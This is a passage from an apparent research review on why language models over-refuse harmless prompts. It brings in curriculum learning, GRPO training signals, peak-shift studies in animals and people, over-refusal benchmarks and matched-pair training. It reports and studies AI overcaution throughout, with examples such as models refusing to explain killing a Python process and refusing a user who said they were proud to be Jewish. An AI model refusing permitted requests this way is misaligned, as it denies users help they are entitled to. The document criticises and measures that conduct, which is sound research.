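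Developers often train on the same data several times, and in this model that completely removes the benefit of starting with easy cases. The student's error has a single minimum, which the student reaches from any starting point given enough passes, so only the last set of examples affects the result. Saglietti and colleagues restored the benefit by adding a penalty, $\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert W_2 - W_1\rVert^2$, which pulls the weights in the second phase, $W_2$, toward the weights at the end of the first, $W_1$. A curriculum may need a training rule that preserves what the student learned in the early phase.

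Larger networks have many minima, so the order of training could in principle decide which one they reach. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues, 2024) analyzed networks with one hidden layer and used fading in the strict sense, where the signal starts at three times its normal strength and declines. Fading helped most at intermediate levels of noise. With very little noise it could do harm, because the strong early signal led the network to the nearest poor solution. The benefit also shrank as the network grew, because a network with many spare units finds a good solution whatever the order of training. Tests on altered images of clothing and everyday objects showed the same pattern.

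Fading may have little to offer language models, which are enormous by comparison, but that depends on their size relative to the difficulty of the task. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues allow that even very large language models may not be oversized in this sense. Nobody knows whether they are oversized for refusal training.

### Rules first, exceptions later

Over-refusal often looks like a rule without its exceptions. A model that refuses whenever a prompt mentions killing is right about most such prompts in a safety dataset, but it wrongly refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. The closest experiment on teaching order is in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which asked 207 people to classify drawings of bugs as good or bad. The eight bugs covered every combination of two types of wings, antennae and body pattern.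 Classifying by one feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the bugs, and the other two were exceptions.

Everyone saw 240 bugs in five blocks, with feedback after each answer, and then took a test without feedback. One group saw no exceptions in the first block, and the share of exceptions then rose in equal steps to 50% in the last. A second group saw 25% exceptions in every block. A third saw the first group's blocks in reverse order. All three groups saw the same total number of exceptions. For each person, Rubruck and colleagues also trained a separate small network, with 32 hidden units, on that person's exact sequence. They then identified which of ten strategies best fitted each set of answers.

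| Order of exceptions | People: rule plus exceptions | People: rule only | Networks: rule plus exceptions | Networks: rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising from 0 to 50% | 65.3% | 22.2% | 51.4% | 19.4% |
| Constant at 25% | 44.4% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Falling from 50% to 0 | 19.4% | 56.9% | 29.2% | 58.3% |

When the share of exceptions stayed constant, both kinds of learner learned the rule first and applied it to everything. People got only 44% of the exceptions right in the first block, which is worse than guessing. A model that over-refuses makes the same sort of error. It refuses the request about the frozen program because it applies a rule that usually works, not because it is unsure.

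The table overstates how much order matters to networks, because the falling order ends with a block that contains no exceptions and the networks may have forgotten them. Rubruck and colleagues checked this by retraining every network with one extra block of the constant mixture at the end. The falling order then did no harm. The rising order still improved accuracy on exceptions, but only by about 4 percentage points, compared with 6 without the extra block. They did not run a similar check with people. The networks also resemble people partly because Rubruck and colleagues chose the network's learning rate and noise level to match human accuracy. Still, the rising order helped with exceptions at 34 of the 35 settings they tried.

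Their explanation is that learning a simple rule compresses the network's internal representation. After the first block, the network arranges all eight bugs along one dimension, from good to bad, and places the exceptions where the rule would put them. Features the network has stopped using produce almost no activity, and so almost no gradient, so the network has difficulty relearning their importance. A growing share of exceptions forces the network to separate them again.

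This predicts that a curriculum should help most when the learner starts with a very simple rule, and a second experiment with 1,027 people supported it. Before the main task, some people learned to classify other bugs by one feature, and the rest by a combination of two. The curriculum increased the share of people who mastered both the rule and its exceptions from 41.7% to 78.8% after one-feature training, and from 51.4% to 73.4% after two-feature training. The networks showed the same pattern, with gains on exceptions of 5.1 and 1.8 points respectively. When Rubruck and colleagues froze the hidden layer, which prevented compression, the type of earlier training did not affect the gain. If this carries over to language models, a model that already refuses on crude cues should benefit most from training that introduces harmless look-alikes gradually.

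This is consistent with Terrace's finding that pigeons did best when S− appeared in the first session, because people in the rising condition also saw both good and bad bugs from the start. Rubruck and colleagues delayed only the bugs that broke the rule, and Terrace also began with an easy form of S−. For refusals, both results favor training on clearly permitted and clearly prohibited prompts from the beginning and adding the look-alikes later.

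The two methods differ in how many errors they produce. Terrace's birds made almost none, whereas the networks' accuracy on exceptions in the rising condition first fell to about 22%. The result also goes against foodforthought's advice to present the most similar cue before the first lesson has become too strong, because the people in the rising condition did best in the end even though 87.5% of them were following the rule alone in the second block.

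### When every response earns the same score

A curriculum that prevented errors completely would leave one popular training method with nothing to learn from. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works much like REINFORCE with a group baseline, but it also divides by the spread of the scores. Each of the $G$ responses to a prompt gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the response's score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. In practice a tiny constant is added to $\sigma$ to avoid division by zero. As under REINFORCE, equal scores produce no update, because every advantage is zero.

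Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, work out how often this happens when a grader scores responses only as safe or unsafe. If the model gives a safe response with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both kinds is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, the chance of getting both safe and unsafe responses is 99% when $p$ is one half, but about 8% when $p$ is 1% or 99%, and below 1% when $p$ is 0.1%. A zero advantage does no harm on a prompt the model already handles safely, but on a prompt it always handles badly, it gives the model no indication that anything is wrong. In a preliminary study by Chen and colleagues, half of the groups were entirely unsafe.

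GRPO often includes a bonus for variety to keep the model exploring. Chen and colleagues prove that when the scores are all equal and every response within reach is unsafe, the bonus spreads probability more evenly over those unsafe responses. They saw the same effect in training, where unsafe responses to difficult prompts stayed frequent and became more varied in meaning.

A common remedy for wasted groups makes this problem worse. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a large reinforcement learning system, recommends sampling extra prompts and discarding those the model always gets right or always gets wrong. This keeps the training signal strong, but in refusal training it discards the prohibited requests that the model never refuses, which are the ones that most need attention.

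All-or-nothing scores are harder to learn from when a response has to be right in several respects. In *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024) analyzed a learner that makes $T$ choices in a row and updates its weights only if all of them are correct. They found that training time grows roughly as $2^{T-2}/(T-2)$, so a task with twelve choices takes about 50 times as long as one with four. To address this, they propose teaching the components of a task separately before combining them.

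This is a reason for fading unrelated to frustration or inhibition. If a model never refuses a subtly worded request for bomb instructions, the trainer can start with a blunter version that it refuses some of the time. The group of responses sampled for that prompt then contains both refusals and compliant answers, so the model can learn from it. As the model improves, the trainer can make the wording subtler, always keeping to prompts with mixed results, because the method works only if the model makes some errors.

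Demonstrations avoid the problem. In supervised training, the push on the raw score of the correct next token is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. The model can therefore still learn from prompts it already handles correctly, though less as $p$ rises, and it learns fastest from demonstrations of responses it would almost never give.

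Chen and colleagues' method, Beacon, adds demonstrations of safe responses to GRPO. Ordinary GRPO lowered Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, only from 38.2% to 32.6%, while Beacon lowered it to 3.2%. Beacon also makes several other changes, including filtering the samples and using separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, so the improvement can't be attributed to the demonstrations alone.

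Another result from the same comparison is relevant to Terrace's claim that errors cause inhibition. DirectRefusal, a method that trains models on demonstrations of short refusals, raised over-refusal on four models from about 1% or less to between 32% and 50% on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Beacon kept the figure at 1.2% or less. Over-refusal rose under DirectRefusal even though the models had learned to refuse from correct examples alone, with no penalties for wrong answers.

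### How many errors are best?

If some training methods depend on errors, there may be an ideal error rate. Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019) derived one in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* for a learner that sorts stimuli into two classes. The learner's evidence is $h = \Delta + n$, where $\Delta$ is the stimulus's distance from the boundary between the classes and $n$ is normally distributed noise. An error occurs when the noise carries $h$ across the boundary, which happens with probability $F(-\beta\Delta)$. Here $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\beta$, the learner's precision, is one divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

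Learning raises the precision $\beta$, and errors fall as $\beta$ rises at a rate of $\Delta\,p(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the stimulus's distance from the boundary and $p$ is the normal density. This rate is close to zero for stimuli at the boundary, where better precision hardly helps, and for very easy ones, where almost no errors are left to remove. It is highest at $\Delta = 1/\beta$, where the error rate is $F(-1)$, or 15.87%. As the learner improves, the trainer has to use harder stimuli to keep the error rate at that level. Wilson and colleagues confirmed the prediction in simulations, including one with a small network that learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even.

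On this account, Terrace's procedure keeps the learner where learning is slowest. But the result assumes that there are two classes, that the learner follows the gradient of its error rate and sees one example at a time, and that learning changes only the amount of noise. With other noise distributions, the ideal accuracy is 82% or 75%. A learner that remembers every example perfectly and combines them by Bayes's rule has no ideal difficulty, because the order of examples doesn't affect what it learns.

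GRPO has a different optimum again, with the strongest signal at 50% accuracy. According to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), when responses are simply right or wrong, each right response gets an advantage of $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of right and wrong responses in the group. The absolute values of all the advantages sum to $2\sqrt{n^+n^-}$. For a group of eight, this total is 8 when half are right, 5.3 when seven are right and zero when all are. A larger total doesn't guarantee faster learning, however.

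These figures all measure how fast a learner improves once it has found the feature relevant to the task. Pashler and Mozer's students had to find the feature first, and very easy practice did not hurt their learning. In the version with the larger horn difference, the fading group answered 98.1% correctly in the second half of training and maintained that accuracy on the test. An error rate near 15% is a reasonable target for refining a decision boundary, but the theory behind it is no reason to avoid easy examples at the start.

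### Safety data sorted by difficulty

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, by Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), comes closest to testing these ideas on refusals. They used direct preference optimization, a form of preference training that limits how far the model moves from a fixed reference model. In each pair, the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. They started with three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters from which others had removed the safety training. To measure a pair's difficulty, they had the model answer the prompt and compared its answer with both responses. A pair was easy if the answer resembled the safe response and hard if it resembled the unsafe one.

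Kumar and colleagues sorted the pairs into three stages of increasing difficulty and gradually introduced harder pairs within each stage. The model trained in each stage became the reference for the next. This is close to Saglietti and colleagues' remedy, because each phase of training is tied to the result of the previous one. Compared with ordinary preference training, the curriculum reduced harmful responses on unfamiliar sets of prompts by 13.6 percentage points, and the success rate of five kinds of jailbreak (prompts and other tricks designed to defeat a refusal) by 16.5 points. Over-refusal stayed near zero, and the curriculum matched the ordinary method with three quarters of the data.

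These gains are larger than the theory of oversized networks would suggest. The easy-to-hard order may not explain all of the improvement, since the changing reference model could help by itself. The measure of difficulty also has little to do with the refusal boundary, because it depends on how the model responds. A blatantly harmful request counts as hard if the model readily complies. Every rejected response is unsafe, so no pair teaches the model that a needless refusal is the worse choice.

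Nobody appears to have tested fading on refusals directly. A test would start with pairs of prompts, one clearly permitted and one clearly prohibited, and rewrite them in small steps until they differed only in the detail that matters under the policy. One copy of a model would train on the steps in order, and another would train on the same prompts shuffled. Both would finish training on the same mixture of prompts, as in Rubruck and colleagues' extra block, so that forgetting could not be mistaken for an effect of order.

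## How refusal spreads to harmless prompts

Refusal training covers a tiny share of the requests a model will later receive, so most of its refusals depend on generalizing from similar prompts. One result is over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which a model trained to refuse toxic prompts more often also refuses more of the harmless prompts that look like them, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Psychologists have measured this kind of spread in animals since the 1950s, and their work on peak shift suggests which harmless prompts a model is most likely to refuse.

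### Peak shift in pigeons

To measure a generalization gradient, an experimenter rewards a pigeon for pecking at one color, then shows it a range of colors and counts the pecks at each. A pigeon trained with a single color normally pecks most at that color and less at colors further from it in either direction, as Lee and Livesey (2018) explain in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*.

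Adding an S− moves the peak. In an experiment reported briefly in 1957 and fully in 1959, H. M. Hanson gave pigeons food for pecking at a light of 550 nanometers (S+) but not at one of 560 (S−). When tested, the pigeons strongly preferred 540 nanometers to the 550 that had earned them food. But Livesey and McLaren (2009), in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*, point out that pecking dropped sharply at 530, so the birds had not learned a rule such as "the shorter the wavelength, the better."

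Spence had offered an explanation in 1937, two decades before Hanson's experiment, in his theory that an animal responds to the difference between excitation and inhibition. Suppose excitation spreads from S+ and inhibition from S− in bell curves of the same width, and the inhibition is 0.6 times as strong:

$$V(x) = e^{-(x-550)^2/450} - 0.6\,e^{-(x-560)^2/450}$$

| Wavelength (nm) | 530 | 535 | 540 | 545 | 550 | 555 | 560 |
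|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Inhibition | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Net strength | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

Moving from 550 to 545 nanometers lowers excitation by only 0.05, because the curve is nearly flat at its top, but it lowers inhibition by 0.12. The net peak is at about 544. The shift depends on S− being close. With S− at 590 instead of 560, the peak would move by less than one nanometer.

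Spence's subtraction can't explain why Hanson's birds pecked more at their new peak than birds trained on 550 alone, because inhibition can only lower responding. Later theories avoid this problem by letting the learner correct its errors. If training adjusts the heights of the two bell curves until the net strength is exactly 1 at S+ and 0 at S−, excitation reaches about 2.8 and inhibition about 2.2. The net strength at 540 is then 1.31, well above the 1 at S+. Livesey and McLaren say that theories of this kind, some of them small neural networks, fit animal data very accurately.

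Language models also learn by correcting errors, and something like a generalization gradient follows from the mathematics. Let $f(x)$ be a model's tendency to refuse prompt $x$. A small training step on another prompt, $x_i$, changes that tendency by approximately

$$\Delta f(x) \approx \eta\, e_i\, \nabla_\theta f(x_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $e_i$ is the correction that $x_i$ calls for. The dot product takes the place of the bell curve. It is large when the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way, and that need not match a person's idea of similarity. A shared word such as "kill" could bring two prompts close together even if their meanings have nothing in common. Prompts also differ in far more than one dimension, so nobody can say in advance what shape the gradient will have.

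### Answering or refusing as the response

To apply Spence's model to refusals, suppose that the response is answering, with a harmless prompt at 550 as S+ and a harmful one at 560 as S−. Excitation alone would give a harmless boundary prompt at 555 a response strength of 0.95, but inhibition lowers this to 0.38. The language model would answer most readily at about 544, on prompts more innocuous than those in its training. Over-refusal should therefore be worst for the harmless prompts closest to the harmful ones and fade with distance.

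The starting point in this version is wrong, however. A model that already follows instructions will answer almost anything when refusal training begins, so its excitation is closer to a flat line than to a bell curve. Subtracting the same inhibition from a constant 1 leaves 0.40 at 560, 0.52 at 550, 0.75 at 540 and 0.92 at 530. The result still shows over-refusal, but it doesn't show a peak shift because the excitation has no peak.

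If we treat refusing as the response instead, the harmful prompt becomes S+ and the table is reversed. Training on the harmless prompt now *protects* against over-refusal by lowering the tendency to refuse at 550 from 0.80 to 0.20. The strongest refusals shift to about 566, to requests somewhat more harmful than the ones in training. More worryingly, the tendency to refuse falls to 0.33 at 580 and 0.12 at 590, so a model that worked this way would often comply with flagrant requests unlike anything in its training.

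A model learns both responses, so a task with two choices is probably a better comparison than either version. According to Lee and Livesey, the theory treats each stimulus in such a task as the S− for the other one's response and predicts that the strongest responding shifts outward on both sides. The learned refusal boundary, where the two tendencies are equal, stays halfway between the stimuli at 555 unless one response is stronger. If refusing ends up just 20% stronger than answering, the boundary moves to about 551, and the model refuses most of the harmless prompts between 550 and 555. On this account, peak shift does little damage, and over-refusal comes instead from an imbalance between the two kinds of training, which is one argument for matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

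### Errors and electric shocks

In 1964, Terrace reported that peak shift appeared only in pigeons that had made many errors. Later evidence that birds trained without errors also acquire inhibition doesn't refute this, because peak shift appears near S+, where birds peck a great deal. Perhaps errorless training produces only weak inhibition. With an inhibition of 0.2 instead of 0.6, the peak in Spence's formula moves by less than 2 nanometers, which a test in steps of 10 nanometers would miss.

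In *The peak shift in stimulus generalization* (1968), Grusec reported that errors were not necessary, because electric shocks during S− could take their place. The shocks came whether or not the bird pecked (they were "noncontingent"). Errors plausibly matter to a pigeon because going unfed makes S− unpleasant, and a shock does the same more directly.

The parallel with reinforcement learning on sampled responses does not hold here. When each prompt has its own baseline, equal scores produce no update, so a penalty given regardless of the response cannot train an aversion to the prompt.

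Supervised fine-tuning also differs from Terrace's pigeon experiments, but for another reason. Demonstrations of refusals change a model even if it never writes a bad answer during training, so they could shift its responses under conditions where the pigeons showed no shift.

### People who could state the rule

People rarely show peak shift on simple stimuli. When they sort shades of gray into two categories, they usually become more accurate as the shades get more extreme, because a rule like "darker ones go left" is easiest to apply to a shade that is nearly black. To make such a rule hard to find, Livesey and McLaren trained Cambridge students to sort two greens that differed very slightly in blueness, and showed unrelated patterns between the greens so that the students couldn't compare one directly with the next. The students then sorted eight hues, from green to greenish blue, without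 feedback. Afterward, they wrote down any difference they had noticed between the two training colors.

Of the 74 students who learned the task well enough to be included, 42 described the difference correctly. They showed no peak shift at any stage of the test, and their accuracy kept rising toward the most extreme hues. The other 32 showed a peak shift in the first third of the test, when they were most accurate on hues two steps beyond the training colors and less accurate on the most extreme ones. Their peak shift had disappeared by the end, presumably because the full range of hues had made the rule obvious.

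The students wrote their descriptions after the test, so some of the 42 may have worked out the rule during it. They had also done better in training, so the two groups differed in more than knowledge of the rule. Still, the 32 changed from one pattern to the other within a single session without feedback, which is hard to explain if similarity alone controlled their choices.

A model that reasons over a written policy should resemble the 42 on prompts that some clause of the policy plainly settles. Flagrantly harmful requests would then be the easiest to refuse, however little they resembled the training prompts, and obviously innocent ones the easiest to answer. But the words of a policy often don't settle boundary prompts. For example, whether an answer about explosives is a "general explanation" or "instructions" is a matter of degree.

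Lee and Livesey tested what people do when they have a rule but can't always use it. The stimuli were groups of nine colored circles, and the two categories differed in both hue and size. The researchers told each person to attend to one of these features. In one group, the rule based on that feature worked throughout the test. In the other, it was useful on only half of the trials, and peak shift came back. A later analysis found that people followed the rule if it had applied on the previous trial and responded by similarity if it hadn't. Apparently they had learned what the stimuli looked like along with the rule, and fell back on that when the rule didn't work.

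If models behave similarly, reasoning over a policy will remove much of the over-refusal caused by superficial resemblance, but less of the over-refusal near the boundary. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same prompts with reasoning on and off. One weakness of the comparison with people is that the students' rule concerned a single visible feature, while a safety policy has many clauses, and a model has to recognize which clause is relevant before it can reason about it.

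### Counting refusals of harmless prompts

No published experiment appears to have tested for peak shift in a language model. Such an experiment would use a series of prompts that runs in small steps from harmless to flagrantly harmful, train the model at only two points, and measure refusal at every point. Over-refusal benchmarks cover only the harmless prompts in this range that resemble harmful ones.

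*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, in ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some have a harmless target, such as killing a Python process, and others ask about violence in a video game. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts made with the smallest possible edits, such as changing the Python process to a person. Llama 2, with Meta's system prompt (standing instructions), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It refused 24 of the 25 in which the context made a violent phrase safe, in many cases after identifying that context. Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to particular words, which means that refusal spread to prompts that shared wording with harmful ones even when they were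 harmless.

The experiment also produced over-refusal without any training. Mistral's 7B model fully refused 0.8% of the safe prompts on its own and 9.6% with a system prompt containing safety instructions. The weights had not changed, so the increase cannot have come from newly learned inhibition spreading from one prompt to another. The instructions made the model more likely to refuse, and some of what looks like generalization in a deployed model may have the same cause.

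XSTest soon became too easy. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of test prompts. A lightly moderated model wrote 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one into five that were meant to be safe but look dangerous. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. The resulting benchmark has 80,000 harmless prompts, a hard set of about 1,000 harmless prompts that at least three leading models had refused, and a set of 600 toxic prompts.

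Some refusals on the hard set are probably correct. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass moderation are toxic. In a set of 80,000, that would be about 1,440 prompts, more than the whole hard set contains. Selecting the prompts that several models refuse is likely to concentrate these toxic prompts in the hard set.

Across 32 models from 2023 and 2024, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing safe ones was 0.89. Most models seemed to face a trade-off between safety and avoiding over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found no such trade-off across 21 open-weight models. The correlation between over-refusal and unsafe answers to toxic prompts was −0.03, whereas a trade-off would have made it strongly negative. The last column below shows $d'$ calculated from their OR-Bench results.

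| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 |

The values of $d'$ for these models range from 1.4 to 5.4. They would be about the same if the models differed only in their readiness to refuse, so some models are much better than others at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Airavata, a model for Hindi, refuses harmless prompts more often than the other three and is still far from safe.

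The two studies disagree partly because they define failure differently. Al Hasan and Biswas count a toxic prompt as a failure only if the answer is unsafe, so a model can pass by answering safely, whereas Cui and colleagues count refusals. The rate of unsafe answers also varied substantially depending on which model judged them. Even so, Qwen's results show that very low rates of both errors are possible on the same benchmark, so a model can refuse harmful requests without refusing so many harmless ones.

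Some of the remaining over-refusal is linked to single words in the prompt. In the same audit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory.

### How recent models score

Over-refusal has fallen a long way since the first benchmarks. On the hard set of OR-Bench, Llama 2 70B refused 96% of the prompts and Llama 3.1 70B refused 3%. Developers now report rates below 1% on their own tests. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a review on LessWrong, gives Anthropic's refusal rates for harmless requests as 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.23% for Opus 4.5. In the system card for the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the model's over-refusal as among the lowest of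 any recent model.

These percentages can't be compared with those from OR-Bench, because a developer's own set may contain few prompts near the boundary. The distribution of refusals across topics is more informative. Opus 4.5's refusals were mostly on chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. A gradient would produce this concentration around dangerous topics, but so would a cautious policy on those topics.

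A low refusal rate for the model also leaves out blocks by other systems, which are just as much refusals to the user. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in 2026, Anthropic uses separate classifiers that screen conversations about cybersecurity and can block them. They are meant to stop any search for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, although Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to search for them. Anthropic expects these classifiers to block fewer legitimate requests than those on Fable 5 did, but more than those on Opus 5.

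Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced the newest index on 1 December 2026. The index tests proprietary models through their developers' own services. It includes a version of OR-Bench and combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones of the same type, giving more weight to the refusals. It should be good at detecting crude over-refusal, but it deliberately leaves out subjects on which the right response is a matter of judgment, so it should be much less useful for locating the boundary between what a model answers and what it refuses.

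### Refusals among paraphrases

A refusal rate also can't show whether a model is consistent. Two models may each refuse 5% of harmless prompts, one because it avoids a particular subject and the other because it reacts to incidental wording. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tried to measure this difference. They took 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench and two similar sets, generated five paraphrases of each, and filtered the results to keep the meaning close and the prompts harmless. They then gave the resulting set of about 10,000 prompts to nine models.

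For every prompt that a model refused, Anonto and colleagues found the five most similar prompts that it had accepted. They then gave each pair a confusion score:

$$0.4 \times \text{drift} + 0.1 \times \text{probability shift} + 0.5 \times \text{perplexity contrast}$$

Drift is the average difference between the model's representations of tokens in corresponding positions in the two prompts. Probability shift is the difference in the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens, and perplexity contrast compares how predictable each whole prompt is to the model. A model's confusion rate is the share of its refusals with an average score of at least 0.75.

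Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but their confusion rates were 40.88% and 0.40%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that two models can refuse equally often and have very different boundaries. That may well be true, but the contrast depends a lot on their threshold of 0.75. Mistral's scores averaged 0.737 and Qwen's averaged 0.670, each with a standard deviation of less than 0.04. The threshold is just above Mistral's average and more than two standard deviations above Qwen's, so a modest difference in average scores becomes a hundredfold difference in confusion rates.

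It is also doubtful that a high score means a contradiction, because the score rises as the two prompts become less alike in their tokens and predictability. Refusing one prompt and accepting another that differs by a single unimportant word would be the clearest case of brittleness, yet it would tend to score low. A more direct measure would be the share of paraphrase groups in which a model answers some versions and refuses others.

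The plain refusal counts are easier to interpret. OpenAI's o3, which learned to reason over written safety policies, refused 8.15% of the prompts, compared with 3.81% for the older and smaller GPT-4o mini. Reasoning over a policy evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse fewer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. But the filters admitted only prompts with a middling safety score, so the collection is mostly cases where a rule would be hard to apply. Lee and Livesey's participants went back to judging by similarity in such cases.

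Anonto and colleagues also sorted Mistral 7B's results by how risky the prompts looked to automatic moderation tools. Among paraphrases that kept the meaning but changed most of the wording, the model refused 9.8% of the riskier-looking ones (about 18 of 183) and 6.4% of the safer-looking ones (about 11 of 171). A generalization gradient predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few refusals, the difference could easily be due to chance.

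## Training on matched harmful and harmless prompts

To teach a pigeon a fine distinction, a trainer uses an S− that differs from S+ only in the feature that matters. For a language model, the trainer can use a pair of prompts that share a topic and differ only in what they ask for. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) gives a pair about the Australian Border Force and the refugee policy of 2020. The harmless prompt asks what role the force played in implementing the policy. The harmful one tells the model to argue that the enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. The trainer teaches the model to answer the harmless prompt and refuse the harmful one.

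Some simple arithmetic shows why this could reduce over-refusal. Suppose the gradient for the harmful prompt is $s + d$, where $s$ comes from the shared topic and wording and $d$ from the intent, and the gradient for its harmless partner is $s - d$. Raising refusal on the harmful prompt and lowering it equally on the partner changes the weights in the direction

$$(s + d) - (s - d) = 2d$$

The topic cancels out, so the model learns only from the difference in intent. If the harmless prompt is instead a request for a recipe, with gradient $g$, the sum is $s + d - g$, and the model also learns to refuse the topic.

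Researchers used similar pairs in language data before anyone applied them to refusals. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) describe a method in which people revise a document just enough to change its correct label. Models trained on both versions seem to rely less on irrelevant words. But *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) proves that training on such pairs can work worse than training without them if the edits change only a few of the features that determine the label. The Border Force pair has a related risk because its harmless prompt is a question and its harmful one is an instruction. A model could get both right by answering every question and refusing every instruction to argue.

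### A refusal policy for politics

López-Ávila and colleagues imagine a deployment, such as a civics tutor, that must refuse requests for propaganda and political persuasion but answer factual questions about the same events. They trained Qwen3-8B to follow this policy. A program divided politics into subtopics, listed several points for each, and wrote requests in the voices of 38 personas, from moderate to radical. The researchers then instructed Qwen3-8B to refuse each request and kept the response as a demonstration if the WildGuard classifier labeled it a refusal.

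With one attempt per prompt, this failed for 8,009 of 40,293 prompts (19.88%). A pipeline that keeps only successes silently drops these prompts, which may well be the hardest, since the model complied even when told to refuse. The filter recommended in *DAPO* has a similar bias, because it discards prompts the model always gets wrong. López-Ávila and colleagues tried two remedies. The first retried up to four times with increasingly strong instructions, which left 79 failures (0.20%). The second attached a refusal written for a different prompt, chosen because it didn't mention that prompt's topic. They don't claim that either remedy produced a better model.

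For each harmful training prompt, a generator wrote a pair of new prompts about the same event or institution. It aimed for a clear case for refusal 40% of the time, a borderline case 40% of the time and a mixed case the other 20%, and it rejected pairs that were malformed or off topic. In the main comparison, the researchers added only the 4,986 harmless prompts from these pairs to a training set that already contained harmful political prompts.

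### Why the two kinds of prompt get different losses

For harmful prompts, López-Ávila and colleagues used the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning. For harmless prompts, they penalized any departure from the original model, using the forward KL divergence at each token:

$$\sum_v \pi_0(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}$$

Here $v$ is a possible next token, $\pi_0(v)$ is its probability in the original model, and $\pi_\theta(v)$ is its probability in the model being trained. The resulting push on the token's raw score is $\pi_0(v) - \pi_\theta(v)$, which is zero at the start and grows only as the model drifts from the original. If refusal training raises the probability of opening with "Sorry" from 2% to 30% on a harmless prompt, the push on the score of "Sorry" is −0.28, which makes that opening less likely. Training on a demonstration would instead push the model toward one particular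 answer from the start, even if the model already answered well.

The choice makes sense because training has to change the model's behavior on harmful prompts without changing it on harmless ones. However, it depends on the model rarely refusing harmless prompts to begin with. Qwen3-8B refused only 2% of XSTest's safe prompts before training. In a model that already over-refused, the same loss would preserve the over-refusal.

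### What the harmless halves changed

Training on refusals alone, including those obtained by retrying, raised refusal of the targeted political prompts from 9.47% to 84.75%. Unsafe responses on three general benchmarks of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, even though the training covered only politics. But over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%, which means that much of the apparent safety gain came from the model refusing almost anything that sounded alarming.

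López-Ávila and colleagues tested the harmless halves in separate runs, using refusals from the single-attempt method. On 1,539 held-out harmless prompts, over-refusal fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, or 443 fewer refusals. Refusal of their harmful partners fell from 91.88% to 87.72%, or 64 fewer. Counting refusal of a harmful prompt as a hit, $d'$ rose from 1.8 to 2.9, so the model had become better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, not just more willing to answer.

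The rise to 74% and the fall to 4.16% came from different runs, so the fall doesn't show that pairs can undo the rise, and another comparison suggests they can't. López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on refusals and 5,000 general harmless prompts, with and without another 5,000 harmless prompts from matched pairs, whose answers WildGuard had checked. The values of $d'$ are calculated from their results.

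| Model | Harmless halves | Harmful partners refused | Harmless partners refused | $d'$ | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 90.6% | 53.0% | 1.24 | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 87.8% | 4.6% | 2.85 | 13.2% |
| R1-Distill | No | 85.3% | 82.0% | 0.13 | 18.0% |
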